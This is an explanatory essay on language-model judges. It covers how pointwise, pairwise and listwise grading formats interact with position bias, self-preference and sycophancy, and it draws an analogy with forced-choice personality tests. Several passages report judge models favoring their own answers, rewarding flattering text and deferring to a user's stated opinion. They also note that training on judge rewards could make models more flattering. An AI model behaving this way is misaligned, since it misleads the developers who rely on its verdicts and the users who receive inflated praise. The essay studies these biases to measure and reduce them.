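# Question formats that resist sycophancy and self-favoring bias in language model judges

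## Judge models, their biases and the formats of a question

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers use judge models when no simple program can check the work. A test suite can check whether code runs, and a short script can compare a multiple-choice letter with the key, but neither can determine which of two travel essays is better. A judge model can compare the essays faster and more cheaply than people can, but it has its own biases.

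Some of those biases resemble an old problem in personnel psychology, where job applicants answer personality tests in ways that make them look good. One remedy psychologists tried was a question format that makes applicants choose between statements instead of rating each one.

### Origin and uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model), and was an early systematic study of it. The study started from the observation that people clearly preferred chat assistants trained on human feedback to the raw models underneath, while the standard benchmarks, mostly closed questions with short answers, barely distinguished the two. Measures of overlap between an answer and a reference text did not help with open-ended questions either.

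LMSYS built two tests around human preference. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it with every sentence starting with A. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, and it collected around 30,000 votes in its first month. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. LMSYS had used GPT-4 as a grader in an earlier blog post on its chatbot Vicuna, and according to its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), several other teams had adopted the method by that June.

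Many benchmarks and leaderboards now use judge models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which documents one widely read ranking of models, gives several examples. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, GPT-4.1 grades each reply against a rubric, or list of criteria. On a benchmark of long office projects, judges compare two submissions at a time for depth of analysis and presentation, and the company converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the single-number scores used in chess. To reduce bias toward a judge's own model family, each comparison goes to one judge from a panel of three, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The panel probably does reduce this bias, but if each judge favors its own family, a model from a fourth company still has no judge that favors it.

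These biases don't necessarily ruin a ranking. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that on questions with known answers, rankings from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. That is reassuring, but people need judge models most when there is no answer key.

The third use is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and is updated to earn higher rewards. A judge model can supply those rewards. One experiment in *Rubricon* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scoring every answer against a rubric. The same Gemini model then scored the trained model on 500 held-out prompts, using expert-written rubrics. A quirk of that judge could therefore raise both the training reward and the final score.

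According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek has the model in training grade answers to tasks that are hard to verify, and trains its grading along with its writing. If that model also writes all the answers, a uniform preference for its own text would not favor any one of them. But a preference for confident or flattering answers would favor some, and training could then make the model more confident and flattering.

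### Three formats

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One model replies, "Ten to twelve minutes, counted from when the water boils." Another gives the same answer but begins with a compliment, "What a thoughtful question!" A developer can ask a judge to evaluate these answers in several ways. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists three forms that cover most earlier work, and Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish them by whether the judge evaluates one, two or many answers at a time.

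| Format | The judge sees | The instruction | The verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The egg question and one answer | "Rate this answer from 1 to 10." | A number; the other answer gets its own number in a separate request |
| Pairwise | The egg question and both answers, labeled A and B | "Which answer is better, A or B? Reply C for a tie." | A letter |
| Listwise | The egg question and a longer list of answers | "Rank these answers from best to worst." | An order |

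With only two answers a listwise question amounts to a pairwise one, so imagine a third reply here: "Until it floats."

Real instructions are longer. Zheng and colleagues told the judge to be impartial, to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to give a short explanation before its verdict. In their pairwise version, they also told it not to be influenced by the order or length of the answers or the names of the assistants. Details vary. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) used a scale of 1 to 7 for single answers. Some developers leave out the option of a tie, which matters a good deal when two answers are as close as the ones about the egg.

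Switching from pointwise to pairwise judging changes two things at once, because the judge sees a second answer and must also choose between the two. An experiment that compares only these standard formats cannot show which change made the difference. Wang and colleagues also tested a hybrid format, in which the judge sees both answers but scores each one without naming a winner.

Each format also has practical drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Comparing 8 models takes 28 pairs for every question, and comparing 100 takes 4,950. Pointwise grading avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. A judge may prefer A to B and B to C, yet not prefer A to C. Tripathi and colleagues found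 this in 7.6% of samples with a large Llama 3 judge and 10.8% with a small one.

### Three biases

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan, one by GPT-3.5 and one by Vicuna. With GPT-3.5's answer first, GPT-4 described it as more detailed and covering a wider range of topics. When they swapped the answers, GPT-4 gave the same reasons for preferring Vicuna's.

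They then made the test harder by taking both answers from GPT-3.5, so the answers were often very close in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24% of the time. Both models date from 2023, and near-identical answers are the worst case for order bias. The usual precaution is to ask twice, once in each order, and count a win only when the verdicts agree. A pointwise judge is given only one answer, so order cannot bias its verdict.

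Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own text more than the text's quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answers first on merit. Zheng and colleagues called the effect "self-enhancement bias" and could not determine whether it existed. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, but it also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself.

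Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got around part of the difficulty by holding the answer fixed. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practicing physicians. Then each model ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without the authors' names. For every answer the researchers computed

bias = (average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the author's own judge).

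Rank 1 is the best, so if the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it places it third, the bias is +1. All eight judges favored their own answers, with an average bias of +1.22 positions. This measure doesn't penalize a model for writing excellent answers, because the other judges rank them highly too. However, the baseline is the opinion of seven other language models, not that of a physician.

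Sycophancy is the loosest of the three terms. It means agreeing with or favoring a user's view, or rewarding flattery, beyond what the evidence warrants. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 asks a model what it thinks. The model gets the sum right under a neutral prompt, but here it calls the user brilliant and answers 5. The researchers looked for false agreement and flattery in the internal activations of several open models. They found that the two lie along different directions, and that strengthening one left the other nearly unchanged, so fixing false agreement may not reduce flattery. Their evidence concerns models that answer users and may not transfer to models that grade answers, but it is a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of sycophancy in a judge.

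The first kind is deference to an opinion the user has stated. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. A judge defers in the same way if it picks B because the user wrote "I think answer B is better" above the two replies about the egg. Such a shift is not always a fault. *BASIL* (2025) notes that a change to the prompt may carry valid evidence, in which case a model that changes its answer may be updating rationally. For example, a professional cook's opinion about the egg gives the judge some evidence about which reply is better.

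In the second kind, the judge rewards a flattering tone. The user has stated no opinion, but one of the answers contains a compliment, and the judge gives that answer a better verdict because of it. In the egg example, the compliment is addressed to the user, so the judge rewards a model for flattering someone else. To test for this, Tripathi and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to be exceptionally polite, accommodating and supportive, told it not to change the facts, and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. They call such a property a distractor feature because it can sway the judge despite being irrelevant to the criterion the judge is supposed to apply. A confident tone or needless length can have the same effect.

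The two kinds of bias can occur together when the user wrote the text being judged. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise from language models exaggerates the quality of the user's contributions. A student who asks a model to grade their essay risks getting this kind of praise.

### The applicant's problem

Psychologists count flattery and conformity of opinion as forms of ingratiation. A third form, which *BASIL* also lists, is changing how one presents oneself, as job applicants do.

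Suppose an employer asks applicants to rate the statement "I finish what I start" from 1, "not at all like me", to 5, "very much like me", as in a conscientiousness questionnaire on the psychological testing website PsyToolkit. An applicant who wants the job has good reason to tick 5 whether or not it is true, so the employer cannot tell from the answer who really finishes things. Applicants can also tick 5 for every other statement, such as ones about staying calm or getting on with colleagues.

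Faking is deliberately answering a test in a way that makes the applicant look better than honest answers would. Socially desirable responding is a wider term for any shift in answers toward what people generally approve of, including shifts the applicant does not notice.

Forced choice takes the easy option away. The respondent must choose between statements, or rank them, instead of rating each one. The same item might now read:

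*Which of these is more like you?*

- *I finish what I start.*
- *I stay calm when plans change.*

Test designers pair statements that would sound equally good to an employer, which they call desirability matching. An applicant who wants to look good then has little reason to pick one over the other, so an honest answer is more likely. However, the choice shows only which trait is stronger in that applicant, not whether either is strong.

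A pointwise judge model is like the applicant with the rating scale, free to give every pleasant answer a 9, while a pairwise judge faces something like a forced choice. The comparison is imperfect because the applicant describes himself and has a job to gain, whereas a judge model mostly grades text that others wrote. Test writers also choose two equally attractive statements, but a judge has to compare whatever two answers it is given, even if one opens with a compliment.

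Does the remedy for the applicant also work for the judge? That is, is a judge model less swayed by the user's opinion, a flattering tone, the order of the options and its own authorship when it must choose between answers than when it scores each answer alone?

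## Which distortions a comparison cancels, in theory

Part of the answer is arithmetic and comes from the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 published a theory of how people compare two things. He applied it to many attributes, including the seriousness of crimes, according to *Paired comparison methods* (2007), a chapter on examination standards.

### The applicant's choice

In Thurstone's model each option has a utility, a number for how strongly the respondent feels about it. Nobody observes this number directly. For a personality statement, it reflects how well the statement describes the respondent. Frick (2022), in *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format*, breaks it into parts:

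t = μ + λη + ε

The respondent's level of the trait, such as conscientiousness, is η. The weight λ is how strongly the statement depends on that trait, μ is a constant for the statement, and ε is random error. Someone who must choose between two statements picks the first if t₁ − t₂ is above zero and the second if it is below.

A respondent's choice between two options depends only on the sign of the difference between their feelings about each. Feeling everything one point too strongly does not change the choice, because the extra point cancels in the subtraction. Exaggerating every feeling by half does not change it either, because multiplying a difference by 1.5 leaves its sign the same.

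Brown, Inceoglu and Lin, in *Preventing Rater Biases in 360-Degree Feedback by Forcing Choice*, treat faking as an amount that the respondent adds to the true utility. Let f be the wish to impress, and let d be the statement's desirability, or more exactly how far that wish inflates it. Then

expressed utility = t + f·d

A rating of a single statement rises by f·d. A choice depends on the difference between two expressed utilities:

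(t₁ + f·d₁) − (t₂ + f·d₂) = (t₁ − t₂) + f·(d₁ − d₂)

The argument for desirability matching is that if the two statements are equally desirable, d₁ − d₂ is zero, so the faking term vanishes no matter how much the applicant wants the job.

Suppose the applicant who had to choose between "I finish what I start" and "I stay calm when plans change" has true utilities of 2 and 3 for those statements, so the honest choice is calmness. Suppose also that f is 1.5.

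| Situation | "I finish what I start" | "I stay calm when plans change" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.0 | 3.0 | Calm |
| Faking, both statements with d = 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Calm |
| Faking, d = 1.4 and d = 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | Finish |

With matched statements, both ratings go up by 1.5 points and the applicant still chooses honestly. With unmatched statements, faking raises the less accurate statement's rating by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 points more than the other's. This exceeds the honest gap of 1, so the choice flips. An applicant with f below 1.25 would still choose honestly. Poor matching therefore distorts choices most when the applicant is keen and the two statements describe them about equally well.

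An employer could also cancel the distortion without a forced choice, by collecting the two matched ratings and subtracting one from the other. This would give 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, exactly the honest difference. But a forced choice also works when both ratings reach the top of the scale. If f were 3, the expressed utilities would be 5 and 6, and on a five-point scale the applicant would tick 5 for both. Subtraction would then give zero, while a forced choice would still show that calmness came out ahead.

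### What matching assumes

Test designers can match paired statements very closely on desirability. To build a questionnaire for language models, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 98 statements from 1 to 9. They then used an optimization procedure to choose 30 pairs, each with statements about two different traits. The largest gap in desirability within a pair was 0.18, and the average was 0.03.

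The value of d may not be fixed. Frick points out that matching assumes that everyone finds a statement equally desirable, and that a statement is as desirable next to another one as it is alone. Both assumptions are doubtful. Frick cites an experiment in which people faking for a nursing job claimed more agreeableness than people faking for a management job, so a pair matched for management applicants may not be matched for nursing applicants. Respondents may also look more closely when two attractive statements appear side by side, and notice a difference that nobody saw when rating them separately. In Frick's data, matching was necessary but not sufficient for a questionnaire to reduce faking.

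*Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response* measured how strongly 436 people agreed on the answer an ideal applicant would give, while varying the job and how closely the options were matched. This checks the matching directly, because if most people agree on the ideal answer, applicants can tell which option would help them. Frick reports that agreement was higher where the matching was worse.

Frick also doubts that faking is an addition to an honest answer. In Frick's alternative, a respondent answers each block of statements either from the trait or purely by desirability. The chance of faking rises with the person's tendency to fake and with how obvious the best-looking order is. Matching the statements closely in desirability therefore does not guarantee an honest answer. A determined faker who cannot find the best order may answer at random, which removes the bias on average but gives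 the employer no information about the trait. Thurstone's model with the added f·d is more optimistic, because the honest difference is always present and can decide the answer when the statements are closely matched.

Interviews give some support to the optimistic version, at least for pleasant statements. In *How do applicants fake?*, Fuechtenhans and Brown (2022) had 32 people answer blocks of four statements as if applying for their dream job, then asked how an applicant would decide. When all four statements were desirable, people tended to answer truthfully; one said "there was nothing much to lose, it's all positive". When desirable and undesirable statements were mixed, the right answer was obvious and easy to fake. When all four were undesirable, people worked out which would do the least damage. The equation can't account for this last result, because equally bad statements match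 just as well as equally good ones.

### People who rate other people

Brown and colleagues studied bosses, colleagues and subordinates assessing a manager, a task closer to a judge model's than an applicant's is. They had 4,675 assessments of 922 managers, including the managers' self-assessments. Each rater saw four statements at a time, rated how often the manager behaved as each one described, and then marked the most and least typical.

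Any comparison would have removed inflation that was the same for every statement, but these raters inflated some statements far more than others. The researchers estimated one common distortion running through all the ratings and how strongly it affected each statement. Among bosses, its effect on "Is effective in leading others" was nearly five times its effect on "Pays attention to the political process". Raters inflated what makes someone look like a good manager. In the notation above, d varied a great deal, so comparison alone would leave some of the distortion wherever a block mixed high and low values.

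The rankings still did better than the raw ratings. The average correlation between two raters of the same manager was 0.25 with ratings and 0.33 with rankings. But when the researchers kept the ratings and subtracted the common distortion statistically, the correlation was 0.31, so they got most of the improvement without using the forced choice at all. (The same people gave both kinds of answer side by side, so the ranking task may have affected the ratings.)

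### The same arithmetic for a judge

For a judge model, let x mark a property that should not count. An answer that opens with a compliment has x = 1, and one that does not has x = 0. Let b be the number of points the property is worth to the judge. Then

score = quality + leniency + b·x

and for two answers before the same judge

difference = (quality₁ − quality₂) + b·(x₁ − x₂)

Comparison cancels a judge's leniency, an advantage examiners have long valued. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, argue that when an examiner decides which of two pieces of student work is better, it does not matter where on the scale the examiner would have put either one. *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges* makes the same point, but only for examiners who are consistently harsh or consistently lenient. An examiner who is harsh only toward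 untidy handwriting will be just as unfair in a comparison as in marking.

A comparison also cancels anything else that affects every answer to a question equally. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Differences between prompts, which can't affect which answer to a prompt scores highest, accounted for 74% of the variance in scores. Differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for the other 26%.

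Leniency also cancels when one judge scores both answers separately and a developer subtracts the scores, as it did for the employer. So pairwise judging helps with leniency mainly when the alternative is to compare scores from different judges or to check scores against a fixed pass mark.

If both replies about the boiled egg open with a compliment, x₁ − x₂ is zero and the bias cancels. If only one does, the comparison includes the full bias b, and the judge prefers the flattering reply unless the plain one is better by more than b.

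A user's stated opinion can fall on either side of this line. "These are both great, thanks" applies to both answers and should cancel. "I think answer B is better" applies to one of them, so it acts like a compliment in B alone, and comparison does nothing to remove it. (Here b counts only the part of the shift that the opinion doesn't justify.)

Self-preference is almost always one-sided. A judge that compares its own answer with a rival's has x = 1 on one side and x = 0 on the other. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference with a regression of this kind, using human ratings to measure quality. Its equation includes the judge's leniency, a slope for how closely the judge follows the human ratings, a bonus for the judge's own text, and a bonus for text from the same model family. In the paper's simulated example, the judge has a slope of 0.8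 and a bonus of 0.25 for its own text. If humans rate two answers at 0.5, this judge scores the rival's at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and its own at 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

Asking the simulated judge to choose between two answers does not remove the 0.25 bonus it gives its own. The judge's score rises by only four-fifths of any improvement in the human rating, so a rival's answer must be rated about 0.31 higher (0.25 / 0.8) to win, which here means above 0.81. The bonus cancels only when the judge wrote both answers or neither. Comparisons where it wrote neither are common on a leaderboard with many models, which limits the overall effect, but the judge's own model still gets the bonus in every comparison with another model.

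A developer also cannot estimate b once and subtract it for every judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) fits a model with one term for each judge's severity and another for the extra credit the judge gives itself. Across ten judges, the self term had a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63, which was substantial relative to its average size, so a correction that suits one judge could easily be wrong for another.

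### Small biases and coarse scales

The same bias can also look very different in the two formats. Suppose two answers both deserve 5.1 on a 7-point scale, and a compliment in one of them raises the judge's impression of it by b = 0.2, to 5.3. If the judge must report whole numbers, it gives both answers a 5, and a developer reading the scores sees no bias. If it must instead choose between them, it picks the flattering answer, because 5.3 is higher than 5.1. It does the same on every pair like this one, so the developer sees the flattering answer win 100% of the time.

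The claim that the flattering answer wins every time assumes a judge without random error. If each impression varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the flattering answer wins about 61% of the time. Allowing ties can hide the bias again. If the judge calls a tie whenever the difference is below 0.25, a difference of 0.2 disappears, as it did in the rounding.

Even when scores are rounded, a bias can show up in the average over many answers. If the quality of the answers is spread evenly along the scale, an extra 0.2 carries one answer in five over a rounding boundary, for instance from 5.4 to 5.6. Each of those answers gains a full point, so the average rises by 0.2. But scores often bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' scores concentrate near the top of the scale. Two of the judges gave averages between 7 and 8 out of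 10 even to the answers that had been rejected as the worse of a pair. If nearly every answer gets an 8, a small bias may not change even the average.

A longer scale helps somewhat. When Wang and colleagues had judges score answers one at a time, going from 9 possible scores to 99 greatly reduced ties, except where they took the judge's single most likely score. But a judge may use only some of the scores available. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge could give any score from 0 to 100 and used only about 20 different values.

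Another remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this average instead of a single reported score. A judge that puts 90% on a 5 and 10% on a 6 gives 5.1, and one that puts 70% on a 5 and 30% on a 6 gives 5.3. The most likely score is 5 in both cases, but the averages distinguish them without a comparison.

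*TrustJudge* also treats it as an inconsistency when a judge gives two answers the same score and then picks a winner in a comparison. It attributes this to a coarse scale hiding a real difference in quality, which is often right. When Landesberg switched the GPT-5 judge from separate scores to pairwise verdicts on the same pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels had a preference, the pairwise verdicts were 78.5% accurate. But a forced choice reveals small biases just as it reveals small differences in quality, and when two answers are equally good, it can reveal only bias.

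### The extra term for order

Listing two answers together creates a distortion that separate scoring cannot have. Let p be the advantage of coming first, negative if the judge favors the second place. The judge then picks the first answer if

(quality₁ − quality₂) + b·(x₁ − x₂) + p > 0

This advantage can also mask other biases. Suppose two answers are equally good, p is 0.3, and the compliment is worth 0.2. With the compliment in the second answer, the sum is −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1 and the first answer wins. With the compliment in the first answer, the sum is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the first answer wins again. A developer who asks in both orders and counts only consistent verdicts would record no winner, and might conclude that compliments don't affect the judge.

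### Where the analogy with applicants holds

Forced choice with applicants relies on three conditions: the distortion affects both options equally, the applicant cannot tell which option will be rewarded, and the two statements measure different traits. A judge model only partly meets these conditions.

In theory, a comparison cancels distortions that affect both answers equally, such as a judge's leniency or wording in the prompt that praises or criticizes both answers together. Compliments, length, a confident tone and authorship usually affect the two answers differently, so a developer who wants to balance them has to rewrite the answers.

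A judge has no job to gain, so the nearest equivalent to knowing "which option pays" is being able to tell which answer has the favored property. The judge can recognize a compliment because it is in the text, and it knows the user's favorite if the user names it. It may not be able to tell who wrote an answer. A developer can remove the model's name, but the judge may still respond to a familiar style.

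The requirement that the two options describe different traits is not met at all when a judge compares answers, and this may be the most important difference between judges and applicants. An applicant who finds two statements equally flattering can still choose based on whether they are more persistent or more calm. A judge compares two answers on the same quality, so if they are equally good, the only honest verdict is a tie. If ties aren't allowed, even a slight bias can decide the choice.

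The usual experiment on judges therefore reverses the design of the usual personality test. The test designer matches the options on the distracting feature so that the applicant's traits determine the choice, whereas a researcher who gives a judge two answers of equal quality leaves the distracting feature to determine it. Such pairs are excellent for finding a bias, but they don't cancel it. To cancel it as the personality test does, a developer would need pairs that differ in quality but are alike in tone, length and authorship.

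An employer also wants to learn about the person making the choice, while a chatbot developer wants to learn about the answers being compared. Examiners comparing two scripts are in the same position as a language model judge. Their method is meant to remove the effect of how severely each examiner marks, but not necessarily the effect of a preference for particular kinds of writing.

### What the later evidence should show

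If b stays the same size in both formats, the arithmetic gives these predictions:

| Distortion | Two separate scores | A forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is lenient or harsh overall | Both scores shift | No effect |
| Both answers flatter equally | Both scores rise | No effect |
| One answer flatters, or sounds more confident | Its score rises by b, which rounding may hide | It gains b and can win close pairs |
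| The user names a favorite | The same | The same |
| The judge wrote one of the answers | The same | The same |
| One answer comes first | No effect | One place gains an advantage |

This condition may not hold, because seeing a second answer may change b itself. Brown and colleagues suggest that people distinguish behaviors more finely when they compare them, and a judge might likewise pay more attention to substance when comparing answers. But comparison could also strengthen the effect of flattery, since a compliment may stand out more next to a reply without one. Landesberg cites earlier work in which comparative formats amplified judges' biases. If an experiment finds that pairwise judging greatly reduces the effect of flattery that appears in only one answer, cancellation cannot be the reason. The second answer or the act of choosing must have changed how the judge weighs flattery.

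Such an experiment needs a common unit. A rise of 0.2 points in one format and a win rate of 61% in the other can come from the same bias, as in the example with random error, so a researcher can't tell which format is more biased by comparing the two numbers directly. One solution is to turn the separate scores into verdicts by checking which answer scored higher, then count how often the flattering answer wins in each format. The researcher still has to decide how to count ties.

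## What is lost when scores only rank: ipsative scoring

Forced choice stops an applicant from ticking 5 for every statement, even if the applicant deserves a 5 on all of them.

### Two applicants with one profile

Suppose Ana and Ben take a questionnaire with ten blocks. Each block contains a statement about conscientiousness, one about calmness and one about sociability, and they rank the three from most to least like them. Traditional scoring gives 2 points to the trait ranked highest, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, so each block is worth 3 points and everyone finishes with a total of 30.

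Ana is far above Ben on all three traits. The table gives their true levels, in standard deviations from the population average, and the scores they would get if they answered honestly and without error.

| | Conscientiousness | Calmness | Sociability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, true level | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | |
| Ben, true level | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | |
| Ana, score | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
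| Ben, score | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The employer cannot tell them apart. Ben even gets the highest possible score for conscientiousness, although he is below average on it.

Scores that divide a fixed total among traits are called ipsative. They show which of a person's traits is strongest, but they can't be used to compare one person with another. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, repeat an old example about scientists. Their average score for aesthetic interests may be low simply because their score for theoretical interests is so high, so the low score doesn't show that scientists care less about beauty than other people do.

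The fixed total also distorts correlations. If the total never varies, its variance is zero, and the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. For k scales that each have variance v, with an average covariance of c between two scales,

k·v + k(k − 1)·c = 0, so c/v = −1/(k − 1)

The average correlation between scales is therefore −0.5 with three scales and about −0.03 with thirty, regardless of how the traits are actually related. The scales' covariances with any outside measure must also sum to zero, so if conscientiousness predicts good work, at least one other scale must appear to predict bad work.

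A quasi-ipsative format loosens this constraint by letting the total vary. For example, the designer might leave the sociability statements unscored. An applicant who ranks sociability first then earns 1 point from the block, and one who ranks it last earns 3. Ana and Ben would still get the same scores under any scoring rule, because they give identical rankings. Telling them apart requires a question they would answer differently.

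### Recovering the level from choices

Item response theory is a family of statistical methods that estimate a trait from how likely people at each level are to give each answer. In *Item response modeling of forced-choice questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares applied it to Thurstone's model of choice, and the result is called Thurstonian item response theory. With the earlier notation, in which a statement's utility is μ + λη + ε, the probability of choosing statement 1 over statement 2 is

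P = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂ + λ₁η₁ − λ₂η₂) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ψ² is the variance of a statement's random error. The software estimates each statement's constants from everyone's answers, then searches for the trait levels that best explain each person's choices.

Whether it can find those levels depends on the weights λ. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose between "I finish what I start" and a statement about calmness. Assume both statements have the same μ and each utility has a total variance of 1, so ψ² = 1 − λ².

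| Statement about calmness | λ₁ and λ₂ | Ana picks "I finish what I start" | Ben picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I stay calm when plans change" | 0.8 and 0.8 | 68% | 68% |
| "I stay calm when plans change" | 0.95 and 0.65 | 83% | 58% |
| "I lose my temper when plans change" | 0.8 and −0.8 | 99% | 8% |

With equal weights, the choice depends only on the difference between the two traits, which is the same for Ana and Ben. With unequal weights, it also depends slightly on the overall level of the traits. The statement about losing one's temper is negatively keyed, meaning that agreeing with it indicates a low level of the trait. Its negative weight turns the subtraction into an addition, so the choice depends on the sum of the two traits, and Ana and Ben answer very differently.

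*On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models* (Bürkner, Schulte and Holling, 2019) simulated the answers of 2,000 people to tests of three to five traits, with 9 to 27 blocks per trait. Reliability was measured as the squared correlation between true and estimated trait levels. In the tabulated conditions, it was 0.88 to 0.96 when the tests mixed positive and negative statements, but only 0.39 to 0.85 when every statement was positive.

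Adding blocks improved the model's estimates but removed only part of the problem. In one simulation with 27 blocks per trait, the true traits were uncorrelated, yet the estimates from all-positive statements correlated at −0.26 to −0.48, not far from the −0.5 of purely ipsative scores.

### The dispute over positive statements

The obvious remedy is to include negative statements, but this undoes the matching for desirability. No applicant who wants the job will claim to lose their temper. Ben would choose that statement 92% of the time if he answered honestly, but as an applicant he will choose "I finish what I start", as Ana does, so the pair no longer distinguishes them. Bürkner and colleagues conclude that a block can't mix positive and negative statements and still be matched for desirability. They add that simulations with mixed blocks overstate the accuracy of real tests, because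 the simulated people never fake.

Another remedy is to measure many traits, since few people are high or low on all of them, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares applied their model to a commercial questionnaire for sales and customer service staff, with 16 traits and 32 blocks of four positive statements, and reported scores free of the ipsative problems. Bürkner and colleagues also got accurate scores from positive statements alone when they simulated 30 traits. But Schulte and colleagues (2020) found that scores remain partly ipsative even with 30 traits, which casts doubt on the simulation result that Schulte had helped to publish a year earlier. *On the information obtainable from comparative judgments*, however, argues from a mathematical analysis that a well-designed test can reduce faking and still be accurate enough for decisions about individuals.

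The disagreement is mostly about long tests. When a test measures three to five traits and uses only positive statements, the simulations give little reason to trust comparisons between people. Okada and colleagues used this kind of scoring on five traits in their questionnaire for language models, but their respondents graded each comparison from 1 to 7, which provides more information than just choosing one statement.

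### Four wrong answers and a leaderboard

Pairwise judging also distributes a fixed total of wins. Each comparison without a tie produces one win, so if every answer in a pool is compared with every other equally often, the average win rate is 50%, however good or bad the answers are.

Developers usually convert the wins into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a close relative of Thurstone's. It gives each competitor a strength θ and sets the probability that i beats j at

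P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Elo ratings express the same thing in other units, so that

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

For example, *DSArena* (2026) ranks language models by people's votes on their data science reports. Claude Opus 5 has a rating of 1,858 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,725. The 133-point gap means there is about a 68% chance that a voter prefers the report by Opus. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged, because it depends only on the difference between the ratings. The ratings therefore can't show how many of the reports are correct.

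Suppose four models answer the question about boiling an egg for a firm yolk, and all four answers would leave the yolk soft or raw. A sensible judge compares each pair of answers 100 times and tends to prefer the one that would get the yolk closer to firm.

| Answer | Wins out of 300 | Win rate | Elo rating (average set to 1,500) | Firm yolk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six minutes." | 256 | 85% | 1,761 | No |
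| "Four minutes." | 188 | 63% | 1,587 | No |
| "Two minutes." | 112 | 37% | 1,413 | No |
| "Thirty seconds." | 44 | 15% | 1,239 | No |

The best of these answers scores 174 points above the next, a larger gap than the one at the top of *DSArena*. The judge is right that six minutes is better than four. But four excellent answers that the judge rated just as far apart would produce the same table.

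A developer can recover some of the missing information by including an answer already known to be acceptable in the comparison. If another answer ranks above it, the judge considers that answer at least acceptable, not just better than the others. Pointwise scores can also, in principle, show that every answer is bad, but they probably won't if the judge's scores bunch near the top of the scale.

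### Whether verdicts fit one scale

Rating competitors also means assuming that one number for each is enough to explain the verdicts. If a judge violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce its choices. Scoring answers separately cannot produce such a cycle if each answer keeps a single score, because numbers always have an order.

As a baseline, a judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because three comparisons among three answers have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles.

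In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models on answers from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity in 4.0% to 8.5% of cases, most often when the three competing models were close in ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 21% to 23%, not much better than chance. Order bias was part of the cause, but GPT-4-Turbo also violated transitivity on questions where swapping the answers never changed its preference.

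The violations nearly disappeared when the researchers averaged over all the questions. Among 20 models, they found no cycles in the overall win rates, only milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o overall, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

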